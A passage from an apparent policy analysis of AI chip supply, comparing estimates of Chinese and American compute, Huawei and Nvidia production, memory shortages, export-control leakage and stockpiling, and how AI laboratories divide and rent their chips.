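This differs from ChinaTalk's 14% because ChinaTalk includes rented chips abroad, while the explorer assigns each chip to the country it is in. A chip in Johor counts as Malaysian even if ByteDance uses it. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's share falls to 9%. Epoch's smuggling report treats 660,000 H100e as roughly a third of China's total, which implies a stock of just under 2 million. The estimates for chips inside China therefore agree fairly well, at about 1.8 to 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, but they share many inputs and so could share mistakes.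 In April 2026, Epoch AI found that its ownership data had double-counted about 1 million H100e worldwide, equal to more than half of its estimate for China.

Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about as much computing power as China had at home at the start of the year.

Published figures for the American lead range from 6 to 49 times, mostly because they compare different things. *Recursive Self-Denial*, from the consultancy Rhodium Group, compares chips installed in the United States with all the chips Chinese companies can use, wherever they are. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts only chips made in 2026.

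| Source | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chips located in each country, sold since 2022 | 7 times |
| Rhodium Group | US chips against all that Chinese firms can use, 2027 | 6 times |
| Rhodium Group | The same, without smuggling, unregulated renting or H200 licences | 12 times |
| King | Chips owned, projected for 2026 | over 20 times |
| IFP | Chips made in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 times |

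The American lead is larger when chips are counted by owner rather than by user, because American companies own most of the chips that Chinese companies rent. It is also larger for new chips than for installed chips, because American purchases have grown so fast. These definitions don't explain all of the differences between estimates. Even with the leaks closed, Rhodium expects a smaller lead in 2027 than King projects for 2026, presumably because Rhodium assumes more Chinese production.

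Estimates agree more closely on how much computing power the controls let through. In ChinaTalk's count, smuggled and rented chips make up 52% of what Chinese companies can use. Rhodium forecasts that stopping both smuggling and rental and withdrawing the H200 licences would double the American lead, which implies that these three sources supply half of the Chinese total. If either estimate is roughly right, the controls have kept Chinese companies far behind while letting through about as much computing power as those companies get by other means.

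### A forecast for 2026

Such estimates can go wrong quickly, as a forecast published in The Substrate in early 2026 did. The forecast was for China to acquire computing power equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips during the year, or about 800,000 H100e. Legally imported H200s would supply 60% of this, about 480,000 chips. Huawei's domestic production would supply another 25%, and the rest would come from smuggling and from Huawei chips made abroad through intermediaries.

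By early December, known H200 deliveries to the mainland came to only tens of thousands. If 50,000 arrived and every other source delivered the forecast amount, H200s supplied about 14% of the new computing power instead of 60%.

The forecast was much more accurate about what the US government and Nvidia would do. If the 600,000 H200s that AsiaOne reported in Hong Kong are there, Nvidia sent more than the forecast required, and counting them as China's would bring the H200 share to about two-thirds. The forecast did not account for the Chinese government's refusal to let them in.

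Smuggling may have filled the gap. The $11 billion of trade that Nanos and colleagues identified would amount to about 600,000 H100e at the price per H100e in the Supermicro case. The forecast included 120,000 for smuggling and foreign-made Huawei chips together. If most of the 600,000 reached China, the forecast's total could turn out about right even though its breakdown was wrong, but the year's records are too incomplete to tell.

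### How much of the total could train one model

None of these totals gives the size of China's largest possible training run. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100e. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, wired together in a few data centres. The other has 7 million, mostly old or built for inference, and its 50,000 best chips are spread across several sites. The article concludes that only the first can train the next generation of models.

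Part of the difference comes from the unit. H100e totals usually compare 8-bit speeds, but Blackwell chips, unlike older ones, can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is about twice as fast. The choice between 8-bit and 4-bit speeds alone accounts for the spread between 21 and 49 in IFP's estimate. Memory speed also matters. A Blackwell chip reads data at 8 terabytes a second, compared with 3.2 for Huawei's Ascend 910C. But the article overstates its case in claiming that more chips could never close the gap, because slower chips make training more expensive but don't prevent it.

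China's actual stock looks more like the second country's. It includes 1.5 million H20s, and smugglers' customers often bought only a few hundred chips at a time. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for a Georgetown University research centre, Tavenner (2026) equates the roughly 450,000 smuggled chips with one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. That holds only if someone could gather the chips in one place, and Nvidia won't repair smuggled clusters. Corvino's estimate of the training pool comes closest to answering the question. If one developer used all 128,000 H100e for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could do a training run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But about twenty organisations share that pool, and the estimate of its size depends on a series of guesses.

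### What China would have had without controls

Counts also can't measure how many chips the controls kept out, because nobody knows what Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. H20 sales allow a rough estimate. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s, for about 220,000 H100e. At $25,000 each, the price in several of the smuggling cases, the same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s. The controls would then have deprived China of half a million H100e on this one product, more than all the chips ChinaTalk thinks smugglers brought in.

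But Nvidia might not have had 720,000 more H100s to sell, and buyers who wanted chips for inference got good value from the H20. Some also bought early because they expected a ban, so the controls caused part of the spending. Without controls, Huawei would probably have sold fewer chips.

Forecasts of the effects of freer trade depend just as much on their assumptions. IFP estimated that if the United States allowed sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for China, its lead over China in computing power from chips made in 2026 would shrink to less than 4 to 1. If every American chip company sold China comparable chips in large numbers, China would have 1.1 times as much of that computing power as the United States. That result requires Chinese companies to buy nearly all the chips offered, which looks unlikely after what happened to the H200.

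## Estimates of factory output

A count of existing chips doesn't tell you how many more China can make each year. To estimate that, analysts start from its factories. A factory prints many processor dies on each silicon wafer, and a packaging firm joins the working dies to stacks of HBM. Every chip of a given design needs the same number of each part, so the scarcest part sets the total:

*finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)*

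Yield is the share of parts that work. Packaging lines can also set the limit if they can't handle that many chips.

Processor yield falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random, the share of good dies is *e^(−DA)*, where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the die's area. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137 mm² phone processors work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The same formula gives about 18% for 665 mm² dies, the size in Huawei's Ascend 910C, and about 35% for 400 mm² dies, the size in its newer Ascend 950. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so the factory gets over three times as many good dies per wafer, though each die has less room for circuits.

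Epoch estimated that Huawei could make another 280,000 910Cs in 2026 from the foreign HBM that Chinese firms had bought before the American ban on memory sales. These firms had about 13 million stacks of 16 GB each, or 208 million GB, and Epoch assumed that Huawei got 80% of this, or 166 million GB. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used some of it to make about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. Those chips hold 97 million GB, but making them used about 122 million GB because the packaging yield was 80%. That left 45 million GB, of which 36 million GB would end up in finished 910Cs at the same yield.

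Small errors early in such a calculation become large ones by the end. If Huawei got 70% of the memory instead of 80%, it had enough left for only 150,000 chips.

### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Epoch added up all of Huawei's sources of memory in this way and estimated that the company would make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 750,000 |
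| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, bought before the ban or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei's chips have a combined computing power of about 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, with a combined 23 million H100e. That is about four times as many chips, each almost seven times as powerful on average. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the most favorable end of Epoch's confidence ranges.

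Epoch's total matches a press report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but this is a weak check because half of the total comes from another press report about Huawei's plans for the 950PR. The figures for smuggled memory are weaker still, since Epoch derived them from unusually high revenues at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls the result highly speculative.

The H100e total also makes Huawei's output look more useful than it is. The 950PR has no HBM, and moves data to and from memory at half the speed of the 910C. Huawei designed it for the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic. For other work, much of its rated speed will probably go unused.

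Later reports suggest that even the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. In September 2026, the market research firm TrendForce relayed a report that CXMT had begun making HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, on a small scale and planned a large expansion in 2027. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

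Prices also point to a shortage. According to Reuters, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the 950DT in September, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Epoch had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar as the 950DT. At $37,000, the B300 offers more than six times as much.

### Why memory is the first limit and chip design the next

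To see what limits Huawei's production, Epoch estimated how much Huawei could make with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and split Nvidia's lead in total computing power into two factors. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM. The product of these factors is a lead of about 200 times. For 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a lead of about 100 times.

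The memory gap narrows because CXMT is starting from almost nothing. Epoch's model, which uses estimates from SemiAnalysis, assumes CXMT will devote 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It also assumes better yields and a five-month delay between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip.

The other factor grows because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print fine circuits in several passes. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its 2026 chips. Huawei can compensate by putting larger dies, or more of them, in each chip. But larger dies are more often defective, and one packaging failure ruins all the parts in a chip. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies,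 which would fit more transistors into the same area. Its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, but Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips with denser circuits in 2028.

With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. This is only slightly more than Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output from all sources in 2026. But the 2028 figure leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of the 2026 total, so it understates what Huawei could build from Chinese parts. Huawei's published plans don't include more of these chips, but it could change them if HBM stays scarce.

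Epoch also calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers could supply to it in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, still only 11% of Nvidia's. This assumes SMIC could make enough processors to match. Epoch considers smuggling on this scale implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte, which it calls a very conservative price.

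That price now looks far too low. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays an account from The Information that a Shenzhen broker prices one unit of HBM3E at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At the broker's price, the memory in Epoch's scenario would cost several hundred billion dollars. Smugglers reportedly attach the memory to processors too weak to need an export licence, then melt it off in Chinese workshops, which cracks or warps many of the stacks. Huawei has also asked some customers to find their own memory for its next flagship chip. The account relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, but Huawei would be unlikely to make that request if it had enough memory.

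### Two views of Chinese production

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire compared the two companies' published plans and projected their output under two sets of assumptions about Huawei.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
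| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Even in the high case, Huawei's share falls although its output doubles each year, because Nvidia's chips are projected to get much faster. Huawei's chips get slower at first, since the 950 has less computing power than the 910C.

McGuire meant the high case to be generous, and described its 2025 figure as double the highest public estimate. But three months earlier, the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 chips, and Epoch later estimated 800,000. McGuire's 5% for 2025 is therefore closer to a central estimate than to an upper limit. For 2026, Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million is halfway between the two cases.

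McGuire also estimated the effect of Nvidia selling China three million H200s in 2026, about three times as many as the American rule allows. China would gain more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If four large Chinese companies split the chips equally and each put its share in one data centre, each centre would be about three times as powerful as the largest operating in late 2025.

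Patel and colleagues agree that the controls work, but are much more optimistic about China's ability to make processors. They expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and Huawei was also building its own factories. They calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited memory. But CXMT could supply only about 2 million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

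The two analyses disagree about which part is scarce. McGuire thinks the 950's weaker specifications may mean that SMIC can't make powerful processors in volume, and suspects that TSMC illicitly made most or even all of the earlier processors. Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC would have processors to spare by the end of 2025. Epoch's explanation for the weaker chip is that Huawei chose smaller dies to improve yields. This fits parts of both views, because SMIC may be able to make plenty of dies if each one is small.

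The disagreement matters most if Huawei can get around the controls on HBM. Extra HBM would do Huawei little good if SMIC is the bottleneck, but if memory is the bottleneck, as Patel and colleagues argue, almost every smuggled stack would soon become part of a working chip. Five million 910Cs would have the computing power of about 4 million H100s, or 17% of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2026. In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but didn't ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. Patel and colleagues see this as a sign that memory is the constraint. It is decent evidence, although Beijing may also have asked for HBM because it thought Washington was more likely to agree.

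Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 looks far too low next to Epoch's 1.5 million. Most of the gap comes from memory they left out. They assumed no smuggling and expected the stored foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. They also dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei then planned half of its 2026 output around it. The two forecasts nearly agree on chips with Chinese HBM, which is unsurprising because Epoch used SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates.

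### Whether the controls speed up China's chip industry

Some critics think export controls will eventually backfire by pushing China to build its own chip supply. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* emphasises the behaviour of Chinese customers. China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into its chip industry since 2014, and wanted domestic firms to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30%. Chinese buyers had been reluctant to switch to domestic suppliers because foreign products were generally better. The controls gave them a reason to switch, since a foreign supplier might be cut off at any time.

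The main evidence is Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market, which rose from 10–15% before the controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. CSIS also cites a projection that Chinese companies will supply half of the country's AI chips in 2026.

However, a larger share doesn't necessarily mean larger output. If China buys 100 chips, 30 of them domestic, and a ban then removes 40 of the foreign ones, the domestic share rises from 30% to 50% with no increase in domestic output. The toolmakers' gains are better evidence of real growth, because many American toolmakers' sales to China were still rising too. But CSIS concedes that those gains probably come mostly from equipment for older kinds of chip, and that in the near term the controls have kept China from getting past 7-nanometre production.

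Profits are another reason to expect growth. Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026) calculated that twelve Chinese memory makers earned 117 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, after a small loss a year earlier. CXMT earned most of it. The profits came from a worldwide rise in memory prices, so the global shortage is helping to finance CXMT, the company whose expansion Huawei most needs. Chinese research is also advancing. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research*, Huawei and CXMT will present new work alongside Samsung and SK Hynix at a leading chip design conference in February 2027.

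Defenders of the controls answer that China needs equipment as well as money and demand. To turn ordinary memory into HBM, a factory has to etch tiny vertical channels through each die, fill them with copper and stack the dies precisely. In September 2025 CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert its production lines, and Patel and colleagues argued that well-targeted controls could slow the conversion massively. The existing controls were less well targeted, as CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools and could still buy the equipment for the vertical channels from Japan. When the United States tightens its rules, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, which gives Chinese firms time to place rush orders.

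In Epoch's most optimistic scenario for 2030, China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, at least thirteen times its 2026 output but only 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Chinese developers would have far more chips than they do now, but American developers would still have several times as many.

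It is harder to say how much of this growth the controls would have caused. China was already subsidising its chipmakers heavily before 2022 and would presumably have continued without the controls. But customers' reluctance to buy from those chipmakers had held them back, and the controls did more to change that than years of government pressure. Lifting the controls now probably wouldn't reverse the change, since Chinese authorities have turned away most of the H200s the US was willing to allow.

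### Shortages outside China

American developers can legally buy any chip on the market, but they can't always get as many as they want. By late 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Microsoft, Google and ByteDance were all scrambling for memory. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) found shortages of all the main parts of an AI chip:

- **Processors:** TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could make. Some customers reportedly offered double the usual price.
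- **Memory:** SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make in 2026. Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of customers' demand for memory.
- **Packaging:** Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's advanced packaging for the year. Google reportedly couldn't get all the capacity it asked for.

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will take time to ease. Samsung is adding almost 50% to its HBM capacity by the end of 2026, but it has only about a fifth of the market. SK Hynix and Micron don't expect volume production from their new HBM factories before 2027. The shortage has also affected the designs of Nvidia, which first described its planned Rubin Ultra chip as having a terabyte of memory and has since reportedly considered versions with as little as 192 GB.

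Finished chips also need electricity. xAI's Colossus drew about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 5.9 million chips that Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2026 would need almost 9 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. This limit probably affects the United States more than China, which McGuire considers at least as good at generating electricity. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, so developers short of power have a strong reason to wait for them.

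For a rich developer, the shortage mainly means higher costs. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company mainly blamed computing power bought on short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals.

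The loss overstates the effect because it includes $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, the operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. That drop equals about $700 million on the quarter's revenue of $17 billion, and the expensive contracts account for most of it. Anthropic could afford this, and has committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. A smaller company facing the same prices would have to buy less computing power.

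### What an H200 for China costs American buyers

When factories are running at full capacity, making more chips for one customer means making fewer for another. IFP estimated this effect for the H200, which uses the same kind of memory stack as the B200, one of Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight. If the supply of memory is fixed, making 100,000 H200s uses the memory needed for 75,000 B200s.

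China would gain 100,000 H100e of computing power, while buyers of the B200, most of them American, would lose about 170,000 H100e. The loss is larger than the gain because a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200.

These figures are upper limits on the production of new chips. They exclude existing stock, and Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Few customers outside China wanted these at the current price, although operators were fully using the H200s they already had. Many American buyers have also moved to chips with different kinds of memory. Suppliers make the various kinds of memory on much of the same equipment, but need time to switch between them.

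Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China by early March 2026. At IFP's maximum rate, they displaced about 190,000 B200s, equivalent to about 430,000 H100e, or just under 2% of Epoch's estimate of Nvidia's 2026 output.

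## Records of stockpiling and of how laboratories use their chips

Patel and colleagues point out that buyers can usually guess what an American chip rule will cover, and that they often get a few more weeks between its announcement and its enforcement. They use that time to stockpile chips. Sales records show how much they bought, and company accounts show how laboratories use the chips they have.

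### What China bought between rules

Until 2025, each American export rule left Nvidia a chip it could keep selling to China until the next rule. ChinaTalk's figures, sorted by period, show how much computing power each rule allowed into China.

| Period | Nvidia chips bought legally | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022, before the controls | 198,000 A100s | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s | 155,000 |
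| October 2023 to April 2025 | 1.5 million H20s | 224,000 |

In the first year of controls, Chinese companies bought two and a half times as much computing power from Nvidia as in the two years before. The controls did little to prevent this. Demand was also rising from a low level, since few companies wanted AI chips when the A100 came out in 2020.

The October 2023 rule had more effect because it left China only a much slower chip, the H20. Chinese buyers bought over six times as many H20s as A800s and H800s combined, but they gained only about 12,000 H100e a month, slightly less than in the year before. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so China's legal purchases made up a shrinking share of the total.

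Chips bought through these gaps stayed useful long after the gaps closed. In September 2025, almost two years after the H800 ban, Patel and colleagues still expected Chinese developers to use H800s for the main stage of training. They expected developers to use H20s for later stages, in which a model learns from large numbers of its own answers, and both H20s and Huawei's Ascends to run models for users. Many companies share the 116,000 H800s, but if all the chips ran for a single day, they would supply about as many chip-hours as DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they could do about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than nine times as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

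### Huawei's stores of processors and memory

In 2024 Huawei stockpiled about $500 million worth of processor wafers from TSMC, which it obtained in breach of the export controls through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million dies, which works out at about $170 each. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip uses one die and its 910C uses two.

That supply was enough for nearly all the AI chips Huawei made in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate its output at 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If one package in five failed, as Epoch assumes, those chips took between 2.5 and 2.8 million dies. SMIC made some of those dies, so Huawei still had TSMC dies left in September 2025. Patel and colleagues expected at the time that these would run out within nine months.

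The United States announced its limits on sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Between those dates, Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China, out of 11.4 million that it supplied in total. Huawei's 910C chip needs eight stacks, so that month's shipments were enough for 875,000 chips, or 700,000 after packaging losses. Huawei made about that many 910Cs in all of 2025. CXMT would need three and a half years to make 7 million stacks at the output Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026.

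Patel and colleagues thought the foreign memory would be gone by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI expects the last of it to go into chips during 2026. The estimates may differ in which chips they count. Epoch subtracted only the memory used in chips made from late 2024 onwards. If every chip Huawei made in 2024 drew on this stockpile, and other Chinese companies took a fifth of it, roughly all 13 million stacks were gone by the end of 2025.

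Either way, the stockpiles delayed the full effect of the December 2024 rule by at least a year. We can't tell from purchase records how large that effect would have been without them. Patel and colleagues calculated that with unlimited memory Huawei would have made 1,175,000 chips in 2025 instead of 805,000, which implies that the rule was already reducing its output by almost a third. But that figure comes from a model of factory capacity. If Epoch is right that Huawei carried memory over into 2026, something other than memory probably limited production in 2025.

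Because of the rush, comparing sales just before and just after the ban also overstates how much memory the ban cut off. Much of the memory Samsung sold in December 2024 was memory Huawei would otherwise have bought during 2025.

Unlike stockpiled parts, which run out, stockpiled machines keep producing. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It had bought almost none two years earlier. CXMT also stockpiled tools in 2024, when it expected to be put on an American trade blacklist. As of September 2025, it was still not on one.

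Chinese companies may also be stockpiling hybrid bonders, the machines that join stacked dies. Huawei needs them for its planned stacked chips, and American rules don't restrict most of them. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Epoch calls this a noisy signal, and the rise could reflect ordinary expansion rather than fear of a ban.

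### Who owns the chips already installed

If new chips stopped arriving, a laboratory would depend on the owners of existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That is about 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold. Google has the most. Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave, probably hold much of the remaining 29%.

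Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million and Meta's AI laboratory 1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory get theirs from their parent companies, which have far more chips than the laboratories use and could give them more without buying any.

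OpenAI mostly rents chips on long contracts, which keep the same ones in its fleet for years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A halt in chip production would leave these contracts in place, but it would hurt OpenAI when they ended or when the company wanted more chips.

Laboratories can also rent chips from one another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed the rival laboratory xAI in February. The deal covered over 220,000 Nvidia chips, and Anthropic expected to have them running within the month (Morningstar, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). That is far faster than ordering new chips, and a production limit wouldn't have prevented the deal because the chips already existed.

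Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to a SpaceX securities filing reported in CIO&Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk's Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion*. Spread over 220,000 chips, that is about $7.80 per chip per hour, compared with a little over $2 for an H100 on a one-year lease in 2024. Some of the chips in Colossus 1 are faster than H100s, but not by enough to explain the difference, so either Anthropic agreed to pay a large premium or the fee covers more than this one site.

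Rented computing power is also insecure. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Anthropic now plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In the meantime, it pays more for short-term computing to get capacity quickly. The research firm Sacra estimates this spending at $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure.

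Rented chips may also be unsuitable for a large training run. Colossus 1, in Tennessee, contains several generations of chip, and in a run that splits work evenly, the faster chips sit idle until the slower ones finish. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* reports that this made it unsuitable for training xAI's model Grok, and that Anthropic uses it for inference. That can still help Anthropic's training if it frees better-matched chips elsewhere.

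### How laboratories divide their chips

A final training run, the one that produces a released model, takes a small part of a laboratory's computing budget. The best-known estimate is for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports based on investor documents put its spending at $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research. Epoch AI doubled the research figure because OpenAI had spread that cost over several years, which brought total research and development (R&D) spending, including training, to $5 billion.

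Epoch then estimated the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, which gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Its central estimate for all the final runs was about $500 million, or roughly 10% of R&D spending and 7% of all computing spending. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last months of the year are projections.

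Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, later disclosed their R&D computing costs when they sold shares in Hong Kong. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared these costs with the estimated training costs of the models each company had released. Final training runs took about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is also about 12%.

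The rest of the R&D budget pays for smaller trial runs, generating training data, and models that the company never releases. These jobs leave chips idle more often than a final run does, because engineers stop to fix errors or wait for results. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. For example, if they used chips twice as efficiently as the other jobs, final runs that took 10% of the budget would account for 18% of the FLOP.

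OpenAI split its computing spending about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after putting almost three-quarters of it into R&D in 2024. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its $6.8 billion computing budget in 2025 on training, a category that Epoch AI treats as all of the company's R&D computing. Even with its large sales, Anthropic spent most of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 on R&D and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

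### How much could move to one run

A laboratory that spends 7% of its yearly budget on final runs couldn't make its largest run fourteen times as large just by moving chips to it, because the yearly share averages over months when no large run is under way. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the start of that year and 386,000 at the end, so it had perhaps 200,000 in the middle. On those figures, the run used between 20% and 50% of OpenAI's chips while it lasted, and adding all the others would have made it two to five times as large. The earlier example of an eightfold increase assumed 25%, which is near the low end of the 20% to 50% range.

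A laboratory that wanted to keep serving its customers could move even fewer chips to its largest training run. Suppose that run already uses a quarter of the laboratory's chips. If half of the chips are used for R&D, as at OpenAI in 2025, putting every R&D chip on the run would double its size. At Anthropic, where R&D may use two-thirds of the chips, the run would grow about 2.7-fold.

Using the inference chips for training as well would be very expensive. At its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would lose about $17 billion in sales during a 90-day training run on all its chips, and more if some customers never came back. It may also be unable to reassign the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run its models for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that these chips make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total.

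The value of the experiments a laboratory gives up is harder to put in dollars, but laboratories act as if it were high. OpenAI's R&D computing budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch AI thinks the final training run for GPT-5 used less computing power than the one for GPT-4.5. OpenAI had the chips for a bigger run but preferred to use them for other work. It had found new methods for the later stages of training and hadn't yet worked out how to scale them up, and it faced pressure from competitors to release a model soon.

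Denain and Wu's data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, but they suggest that companies behind the frontier, too, spend far more on experiments than on final runs. Denain and Wu also looked for signs that these companies need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked for others. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea, as does the accusation by Anthropic that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude to learn from. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and Epoch AI concludes elsewhere that copying isn't enough to remove the cost of experiments. A Chinese laboratory cut off from new chips would probably find it about as hard to stop experimenting as OpenAI would.

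### How long the chips last

Stockpiled chips soften a supply cutoff only while they work and are worth running. The failure rate during Meta's Llama 3 training gives a rough upper limit on how many chips wear out. That rate equals about 2,900 failures a year on that cluster, which would destroy 18% of its chips if each failure destroyed a different one. Actual losses must be well below that, because many failures come from software or cables, and technicians can repair much of the rest.

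Even if 18% of chips failed each year, more than half of the A800s and H800s that China had bought by October 2023 would still be working three years later. ChinaTalk's count doesn't subtract burnt-out chips, but at this rate the deduction for A800s and H800s would be only about 50,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips may wear out faster, since nobody knows how well engineers outside Nvidia can repair them.

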